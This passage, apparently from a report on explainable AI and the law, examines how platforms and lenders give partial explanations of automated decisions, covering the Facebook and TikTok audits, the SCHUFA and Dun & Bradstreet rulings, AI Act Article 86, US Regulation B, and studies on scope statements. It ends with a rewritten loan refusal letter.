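The 35 participants were acquaintances of the researchers, so they aren't a representative sample of Facebook's users. The main finding, that explanations can be incomplete, still holds because a single explanation that omits a known targeting attribute proves it. The apparent rule for which attribute an explanation mentions is less certain, and the researchers present it only as a likely pattern.

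According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), a 2023 update to Facebook's advert explanations added a section called "Your activity", which lists things the user did that influenced the delivery of the advert. Machine-learning models similar to those that deliver the adverts produce this list. It therefore covers some of what the 2018 explanations left out, but it is harder to check, because researchers who buy an advert know their own targeting choices but not which of a user's past clicks affected Facebook's delivery model.

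### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

A video feed has no advertiser for auditors to imitate, so they control the user accounts instead. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated TikTok accounts and compared the reasons TikTok gave for its recommendations with what each account had done.

Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. They may well be true, but they don't explain why TikTok chose the video for one user and not another. Other reasons were false. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, which had never posted a comment.

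Giving a false reason is a failure of soundness, whereas Facebook's main failure was of completeness, because it omitted some of the reasons. Users can sometimes catch a false reason. For example, people who never comment can tell that an explanation citing their comments is wrong. Facebook users had no similar way to discover that an advertiser had also selected them for an interest in debt relief.

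The 34% figure applies to one account at one time and may no longer hold. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings stayed valid only briefly.

In a newer audit, *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether users can change their feeds. They found that marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective direct way to see less of a topic, but that TikTok had made the option hard to find in its interface. When accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the topic often came to dominate their feeds again. Even users who received an accurate reason for a recommendation might therefore struggle to act on it.

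### When one company scores and another decides

A refused loan usually matters more than an unwanted video. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but the company that refuses the loan may not be the one that calculated the credit score.

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court records as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. It cited trade secrecy and would not tell her which factors it had used or how much weight each had. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

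Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a credit score could itself be such a decision. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, that it could, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

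The court reasoned that the score met all three conditions in Article 22. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's scoring was automated. And the score had a significant effect, because the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

The opposite answer would have made the right to an explanation useless in such cases. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation. The lender would have owed one, but the CJEU observed that lenders generally don't have the information needed to give it. If the bank in the loan example had bought its scores from an agency, it could have explained both of its rules, but nobody would have had to explain the score of 52.

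Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision still depends on how much the lender relies on it. Our bank refuses all 270 applicants who score below 60, so its score would clearly count as a decision. If a lender often approved people with low scores after looking at their other circumstances, the score might not count. The court set no threshold, so lenders and scoring companies can still dispute the cases in between.

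### What a scoring company has to explain

The SCHUFA judgment established that a scoring company can owe an explanation, but it did not establish what the explanation must contain. That question came up in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy.

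The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this did not explain her score. The company gave her nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had done enough. CK challenged their conclusion in another court.

That court noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed her to have very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. It appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply the scores it had calculated by the same method over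 a year, so that CK could check all this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step, because most people could not follow either. But the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from giving an explanation.

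The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In an invented example, Dun & Bradstreet might have told CK that it would have rated her creditworthy if she had lived at her address for two more years. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, is partial by design. It would give CK something to dispute if the company had her address history wrong, but would not tell her what else had counted against her. People also often misread counterfactuals, as Xuan and colleagues found.

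The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be sound. If the company had used one calculation for the phone operator and shown CK another, it would have to explain how it reached the result it gave the operator. The court is less demanding about completeness, since it accepts that an explanation has to leave things out to be intelligible.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could keep the rest of its method secret, and an Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot settle the matter in advance. A company that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

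This procedure lets an independent body inspect a scoring model that stays secret from the applicant. An applicant who trusted the score because that body had checked it would have a reason to do so, which the letter alone would not provide.

However, the check happens only if somebody starts a dispute, and disputes are slow. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse in October 2018, the authority rejected the complaint in 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian decision in her favour and the CJEU's judgment. Even then, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU only interprets EU law, and the national court still has to decide the case.

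### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The GDPR's right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output, such as when a loan officer considers a score. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

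Such a person can ask the organisation that used the AI system, not the one that built it, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This could recreate the problem in the SCHUFA case, because a bank that buys scores can explain how it used them but may not know how the seller calculated them. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

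On a plain reading, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, though the start date is not entirely clear. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, gives the new date for Annex III uses as 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. But the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the delay covers only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter.

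A bank could object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections, so no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The wording supports both arguments, and a court may have to choose between them.

Under Article 111, high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that kept an old scoring model unchanged could argue that it never has to give explanations under Article 86.

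### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons for the refusal. It expressly rules out failure to reach a qualifying score as a sufficient reason. The refusal letter in the loan example gives exactly that reason, so it would not meet the requirement.

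According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

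Lenders also have some choice over which factors count as principal. The commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, and also a comparison with all applicants. Suppose a model adds up points for three factors, and 60 is a pass:

| | Applicant | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Time in job | 12 | 20 | 21 |
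| Savings | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| **Total** | **52** | **60** | **72** |

The applicant lost the most points on time in job when compared with people who barely passed (8 points, against 5 for payment history), but on payment history when compared with everybody (12 points, against 9 for time in job). The lender could list both reasons here. With dozens of factors and room for about four, the choice of comparison could determine which reasons the applicant sees.

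The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, so it is worth checking whether the circulars are still in effect. The basic duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applies whether or not they are.

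### What the rules require about the hidden part

All three rules allow partial explanations, but they set different limits on what a company may omit.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a scoring company if the lender relies heavily on its score | The organisation that uses the AI system | The lender |
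| What it must explain about the hidden part | Which personal data it used, and the procedure and principles it applied to them | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The factors that mattered most, but not how they affected the score |
| Would the loan letter be enough? | Probably not | Unclear | No |

None of these provisions expressly requires a lender to tell applicants how often its model is wrong. An applicant could receive a lawful explanation under any of them and still have no basis for judging whether the model is good.

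They also do little to make companies say what they have left out. The GDPR comes closest to requiring this. The Austrian court that ruled for CK in 2019 held that Dun & Bradstreet should at least have given proper reasons for being unable to provide the information. When a country restricts the right of access by law, Article 23 of the GDPR requires that law to provide, where relevant, for telling people about the restriction, unless doing so would defeat the restriction's purpose.

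### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Companies have real reasons to withhold some of this information. A scoring model can be expensive to develop, and a rival that collected enough detailed explanations might be able to copy it. This is a stronger reason to withhold exact weights from the public than from a regulator, who is bound to secrecy.

Another objection is that people would game the system. Suppose a model awards eight points for having $1,000 in savings, because people who save tend to repay. An applicant with 52 points who knew this could borrow $1,000 from a friend for a day and reach 60 without becoming more likely to repay. If many people did this, savings would stop predicting repayment. But the objection is weak for factors that are hard to fake, such as years of payments made on time, and for changes that do reduce the risk, such as paying off a debt. The Facebook audit also suggests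 that secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, since an advertiser who had worked out how Facebook chose which reasons to show could use a popular one to conceal the others.

Cost is the main argument in the debate over the AI Act. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and that the Digital Omnibus mostly delayed the problem instead of fixing it. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) says one aim of the Omnibus is to reduce the regulatory burden. These complaints concern the Act's requirements as a whole. A lender that already has to send a refusal can add a few specific reasons cheaply, as American lenders have done for decades, whereas documenting and testing an entire system costs far more.

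### What recipients believe

Audits and court judgments show that companies give partial explanations and that courts treat some of the omissions as violations of people's rights, but they contain very little about what the recipients believed. Andreou and colleagues did not ask their volunteers what they concluded from an explanation that named video games, and the TikTok audit used automated accounts rather than people.

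In *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) showed 120 participants explanations in the style of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X and had them rate each for qualities such as clarity and trust. Participants generally found the explanations satisfactory, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more favourably, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or style they saw. The result suggests that people can be satisfied with an explanation and still suspect that it leaves something out. However, participants were judging described situations, not decisions about their own lives, and doubting a platform in general is different from estimating how well its hidden part works.

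Court records are a biased source on this question. OQ and CK went to court because they did not accept what the companies had told them. An applicant who read a partial explanation and wrongly concluded that the score must be right would have had no reason to complain, so no judgment would mention them.

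## Telling people what an explanation leaves out

A company that explains only part of a decision can add a scope statement, a notice of what the explanation does not cover. *Explanation Navigator*, by Xuan and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on whether such notices work. In its scenario, which is much like the loan example, a finance company uses an AI system, a neural network, to score customers who want a higher credit limit. Scores range from 0 to 100, and the company approves anyone with at least 50. The network uses six facts about each customer, such as the share of payments made on time and the number of past loans.

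### How people fill the gaps

The researchers first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviews were about Alex, an applicant who scored 31. Participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time:

- a feature-importance chart, which showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the score
- a counterfactual, which gave the smallest changes that would have led to approval
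- a set of what-if curves, each showing how the score would move if one fact changed and the other five stayed the same

For each explanation, participants answered four questions: which three facts mattered most, whether a particular fact had helped or hurt Alex, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four.

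People generally read the available information correctly. When information they needed was missing, they rarely noticed, and answered anyway by making an assumption. All nine people judged how important a fact was from the slope or shape of its curve. Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual had mattered most to the original score.

The curves show how Alex's score would change if Alex's record changed, but it is easy to mistake them for an explanation of the current score, as participants did. Suppose the curve for on-time payments is very steep, but Alex pays on time about as often as the average customer. A change in Alex's payment record would move the score a lot, yet the current record does little to explain why Alex scored lower than other people.

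Xuan and colleagues call these "leaky explanations", after a term from software engineering. A leaky explanation hides some complexity that the reader needs to know about to interpret the rest correctly.

The researchers then tried two ways of supplying the missing information. First, they showed all three explanations together, so that every question was answered on the screen. People tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One participant ranked the facts using the curves, saw that the feature-importance chart seemed to match, and concluded that the curves had been the right explanation to use.

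Participants then asked a chatbot questions, and it replied with a suitable explanation. Some still didn't change their minds about the first explanation. A participant who had read about feature importance kept treating the facts in the counterfactual as the important ones. The chatbot had answered the question without mentioning that the earlier reading was wrong.

Nine interviews can show that this happens but not how often. All the participants had also interpreted the explanations separately before seeing them together, so the interviews don't show whether a well-chosen pair would prevent the mistake if people saw both from the start.

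### A trial of scope statements

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why. For example, it might say that a what-if curve varies one fact at a time and so doesn't measure how much that fact contributed to the current score. The full version, called the Explanation Navigator, also adds a second explanation that answers the question.

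The researchers randomly assigned the online trial's 316 participants to three groups, and each participant saw either feature-importance charts or what-if curves. The first group saw the explanation with a brief note on what it showed. The second also had a chatbot that gave only scope statements, and the third had the full Navigator. Participants in the two chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

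The researchers then took the chatbot away and tested everyone on two new applicants. Participants could answer four of the ten test questions from the explanation. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Explanation and brief note | With scope statements | With scope statements and a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance: recognised unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
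| What-if curves: recognised unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Feature importance: correct on answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Scope statements therefore added 21.0 percentage points for the charts and 17.9 for the curves, and the second explanation added a further 16.0 and 26.3 points respectively. Most questions offered about four responses, so people who saw curves without a chatbot did worse on the unanswerable questions than they would have by guessing. The brief note didn't prevent this. Telling people what an explanation leaves out seems to work much better than telling them what it shows.

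One worry is that the chatbots simply taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. If so, people should have done worse on the questions they could answer, but those who saw feature-importance charts did better on these too. For the curves, the full Navigator raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13.4 points. (The paper's figures for all ten questions combined don't quite match its separate figures for the charts, but they put the three groups in the same order.)

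The trial can't show how much the second explanation would have achieved by itself, because no group received it without a scope statement. The researchers left that group out because the earlier chatbot had not reliably corrected the people they interviewed, which is weak evidence for that choice. The chatbot groups also spent longer on the study, about 16 minutes on average compared with 10, so some of their improvement may have come from extra practice.

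A larger problem for the loan case is that applicants can't ask a letter questions. Participants typed an average of 11 or 12 questions, and more than three-quarters of these went beyond what the explanation could answer (a language model classified the questions, so this figure is approximate). The chatbot could respond to each misreading as it came up. The researchers had also prepared it with mistakes that people made in the interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of mistake. The writer of a printed notice has to guess which wrong conclusion each reader will draw, and can't ensure that anyone reads it.

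The test also measured whether people knew what they could learn from the explanation about how the model works. Participants didn't have to estimate how often the model's scores were wrong, so the trial doesn't show that scope statements correct overconfidence in a hidden model.

### Supplying the missing information

Two of the trial's three researchers had earlier helped develop a similar approach. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that an explanation leaves out too much for anyone to list it all. A full list could overwhelm readers and reduce their trust in the system, and it would teach them little about the model. Instead, they suggest pairing explanations so that each corrects the most likely misreading of the other.

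In one example, an AI system predicts someone's risk of a heart attack. A feature-importance explanation lists cholesterol as the biggest factor, and the person may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. Adding a counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would together change the prediction. Given only the counterfactual, the person might think that blood pressure and exercise were the main causes.

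The paper gives a simple measure of what a second explanation contributes:

new information = information in the second explanation − information it shares with the first

Suppose a second explanation contains 10 units of information. If it shares 8 with the first, it adds only 2 and is mostly repetition. If it shares 3, it adds 7. The formula gives the highest value when the two explanations share nothing, but the researchers advise against that because readers would struggle to connect them. They don't say exactly how much overlap is best. The units are hard to define, so they suggest rough substitutes, such as an explanation's length or the number of features it mentions.

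The 2025 paper did not test any pairs on people. The Navigator trial is encouraging, but it tested second explanations only in combination with scope statements. In the trial's most successful condition, the chatbot could also run more explanation tools on the scoring model whenever someone asked. Our bank will not provide this because it keeps its model secret. It can say that it has not explained the score, but the follow-up explanation would have to come from the part it is withholding.

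The lender could instead give applicants an independent audit of how well the scores predict repayment. Applicants would then learn something about the hidden model without seeing its formula. The trial did not test this kind of substitute.

### Warning people before they start

A company can also describe an AI system's limits in advance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the United Kingdom and an AI system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photos of moles and other marks. Participants judged 15 of the system's predictions. Each came with a melanoma score, a reliability score showing how similar the photo was to the system's training data, and a map of the areas of the photo that most influenced the prediction.

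Beforehand, everyone learned how the system worked, but the researchers varied one part of the introduction:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the system was confident
- two examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction

The last introduction disclosed a real weakness, since none of those changes affects whether a patient has cancer. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, estimated its accuracy, and completed a general questionnaire about trust in the system. The researchers measured calibration as the gap between these ratings and several measures of how well the system performed. For example, someone who gave an average rating of 70 out of 100 when the system was right 80% of the time would be 10 points off.

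Ventura and colleagues predicted that disclosing the weakness would produce the best calibration, and they consider this partly confirmed. Disclosure affected calibration only on the ratings of individual cases, and only for some performance measures. On the general questionnaire, it made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for people's backgrounds.

Even the partial result is hard to attribute to the disclosure, because it comes mainly from comparing people who saw the weakness with people who saw no examples. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the distorted photos, and trust ratings and accuracy estimates did not differ significantly between those two groups.

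People who saw the disclosure still trusted the system, however. Their average trust in individual predictions was about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples.

The cases people saw appeared to matter far more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of photos, and the system did better on some sets than on others. The set a participant saw accounted for just over 30% of the variation in calibration for the case-by-case ratings, while the introduction accounted for about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with a system influences people more than information given in advance.

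Much of that difference could be due to arithmetic. Suppose two people ignore everything they see and rate every prediction 70. One has a set in which the system was right 11 times out of 15 (73%), and the other has a set in which it was right 8 times (53%). The first person is off by 3 points and the second by 17. In the raw ratings, before comparison with the system's performance, the set explained only 6–7% of the variation and the introduction about 5%.

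People also did not become better calibrated with practice. They never saw the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. Refused loan applicants don't get such feedback either.

### More detail, or detail in stages

If a full explanation is too long, a company can show a short version first and provide more when the reader asks. Designers call this progressive disclosure, and it goes back to the Xerox Star office computer and early word processors. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposed it for explaining intelligent systems. A risk-scoring tool could first show the score and a sentence of explanation, then show which features contributed most to readers who ask for more detail.

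In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), 32 people assessed an AI system using descriptions of its training data. The descriptions were either summarized or detailed, and were shown either all at once or in stages.

The detailed versions took more mental effort, but people preferred them, felt they understood the system better, and rated it as fairer and more trustworthy. Presenting the information in stages did not effectively reduce the effort, although people felt they had learned more. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a project page about the same study, claims that staging kept mental effort close to the level of the summaries, but the published abstract contradicts this and is more reliable.

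People can feel informed without being informed, so these results don't by themselves make a case for longer notices. The researchers tried to measure actual understanding by asking people to list the system's strengths and weaknesses, but found the answers hard to mark because people drew different, defensible conclusions from the same facts. In a second paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt warn that detailed explanations may have made people overestimate their understanding. The summaries sometimes left readers doubtful, which could be the right response to a short account.

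Participants also overlooked some parts of the detailed explanations. If a bank put its scope statement behind a "find out more" link, the applicants who need it most might therefore miss it.

The second paper recommends a warning label that states what an explanation is and isn't for. For example, a label on a description of training data might say that the description can help people judge how well the data covers different groups, but can't show whether any single prediction is correct. Anik and Bunt have not tested such labels.

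### Showing the seams

Seamful design shows users selected places where a product's parts fit together badly or stop working. Most software companies instead want their products to feel seamless, so that people can use them without thinking about the parts underneath. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) gives the example of a map of the Wi-Fi coverage in a home. The map shows the dead zones to people who might otherwise reasonably expect a signal everywhere, so they know where not to sit.

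*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to AI systems. In the paper, a seam is a mismatch between what designers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system. In one example, an AI system refuses a loan to Ahmed, a good customer with four active loans. The system was last updated in 2020 and allows applicants no more than three, but a 2021 change in regulations raised the limit to five. Nadia, the loan officer, sees nothing wrong in the system's explanation, which lists the features behind the refusal. If she knew the system was out of date, she could ask for a manual review.

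A more detailed account of the model's features would not have helped Nadia, because the fault lay between the model and the rules around it. She needed one fact about when the system was likely to be wrong. Google PAIR's guidebook gives designers similar advice. It uses the example of a running app that suggests a route after 6 p.m., and recommends telling the user that the suggestions don't include data on street lights. A user who saw only a vaguer message, such as "Be careful on your evening run", would not know what to check.

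Ehsan and colleagues developed a process for finding seams before a system goes into use. A team imagines how the system could fail, works out what mismatch would cause each failure, and decides which mismatches to show users. When 43 AI practitioners and users tried the process, it helped them foresee harms and identify causes. This is evidence that the process helps designers, but the researchers did not compare users who saw the seams with users who didn't.

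The closest thing to such a comparison is a study of a teaching tool. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) draws on seamful design to show people without technical training how a language model produces text. A chatbot displays its reply as finished text, although the model calculates it one token at a time. PatchLens displays the words closest to the model's internal state at each stage, and lets a learner drag a state from one prompt into another. For example, moving a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum can change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

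In a study of 61 people, the researchers compared PatchLens with an established teaching tool. Results on a knowledge test were inconclusive. People who used PatchLens reported less mental demand, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 who used the other tool. But the two tools differed in many ways, and the researchers didn't test whether seeing a seam made people more careful about trusting a model. Seamful explanation is therefore plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

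### The refusal letter, rewritten

The bank's original letter gave the score and the two rules. A version that also describes its own limits might read:

> We have refused your loan because your credit score is 52 and we require at least 60. Your debt payments are within our limit of 40% of your income. A computer model worked out the score from your records. We keep the model secret, so we have not explained how it reached 52. Of our last 300 refusals, 240 depended on the score alone, as yours did. You can check from this letter that we applied our two rules correctly, but you cannot tell whether your records were correct, whether the score is a good guide to how you would repay, or what would raise it. You can call our lending team within 30 days to see the records we used or to ask a member of staff to review your score.

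Only some of these additions have experimental support, and none of it comes from a printed letter:

| Part of the letter | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Names the scoring model as the unexplained step | Indirect. In the car experiments, people gave too little weight to causes covered only by "all other problems", but judged a named cause about the same with or without its details. |
| Says how often the score alone settles a refusal | Untested |
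| Says what the reader cannot conclude | Supported when a chatbot says it in reply to a question, but untested in print |
| Says where to ask | Untested |

The bank could have used a more flattering coverage figure, such as the share of steps it publishes, which is two out of three. The letter gives a count of refusals because its reader has just been refused. Nobody knows how applicants would respond to "240 of 300". Some might realise how much depends on a model they can't check, while others might feel reassured that their case was routine. The figure also doesn't measure how often the score is wrong.

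The list of things the reader cannot conclude is limited to three mistakes that applicants seem likely to make and that could affect what they do next. Xuan and colleagues also advise against presenting every limit at once, because readers would then have to work out which ones matter to them. The bank could choose its three by interviewing a few applicants about the old letter, as the researchers did with their explanations. Li and colleagues proposed licensing statements based on a similar idea for researchers who make claims about monitoring AI, but applicants need something much shorter.

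The phone number lets the applicant act on the rest. It is also the closest a letter can come to the chatbot in the trial, if the person who answers can see the records and has the authority to change a decision.

### What a scope statement can cost

The rewritten letter has about 130 words, and its first paragraph, which serves the same purpose as the original letter, has about 30. A hundred extra words are not many for a loan decision, but people receive notices from many companies, and if every notice became four times as long, readers might skip the parts that matter. A long notice is much easier to justify when a bank refuses a mortgage than when a credit card company explains every payment.

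Scope statements could also reduce trust in a sound system. In the Navigator trial, people who saw feature-importance charts with scope statements rated the charts as less detailed than people who saw the same charts alone. The second explanation removed this effect, and there was no significant difference for the curves. Finding a chart less detailed is different from distrusting the model, and Ventura and colleagues found no sign that describing a weakness reduced trust. But neither study involved a real decision about the participant's own money or health.

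A scope statement is meant to reduce trust somewhat, since an applicant who had assumed that the score must be right ought to become less certain. It does harm when it makes people equally suspicious of good and bad models. A bank could test for this by sending its old letter to 1,000 refused applicants and a new letter containing the statement to another 1,000, chosen at random. Suppose 20 people ask for a review after the old letter and staff find 5 mistakes, while 60 ask after the new one. If staff now find 15 mistakes, the new letter has helped 10 more people. If they still find only 5, it has led 40 more people to dispute scores in which staff could find nothing wrong.

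A bank that discloses what its explanations leave out may also look worse than a competitor that doesn't. Applicants who receive the new letter learn that a secret model decides most refusals, while another bank's customers may never think about such a model. The disclosure experiments suggested that many people don't treat silence as a bad sign. Even a bank with an excellent model could therefore lose customers by disclosing the model's role, unless the law required every lender to do the same.

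Disclaimers can also protect the company more than the reader. Facebook's warning that "there may be other reasons" for an advert was so vague that it could hardly have been false. By contrast, a regulator could check the statement that 240 of 300 refusals depended on the score alone, and penalise the bank if it were wrong. Ehsan and Riedl judge an explanation by what its user can do with it, and the same standard suits a scope statement. Nadia could have ordered a review if someone had told her about the outdated loan limit, but she could have done nothing with a notice that AI systems sometimes make mistakes.

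A bank might even use a scope statement as an excuse. If an applicant complained, the bank could reply that it had told them the score was unexplained. That would not satisfy American law. Even the rewritten letter is legally inadequate because it doesn't name the main factors that lowered the score.
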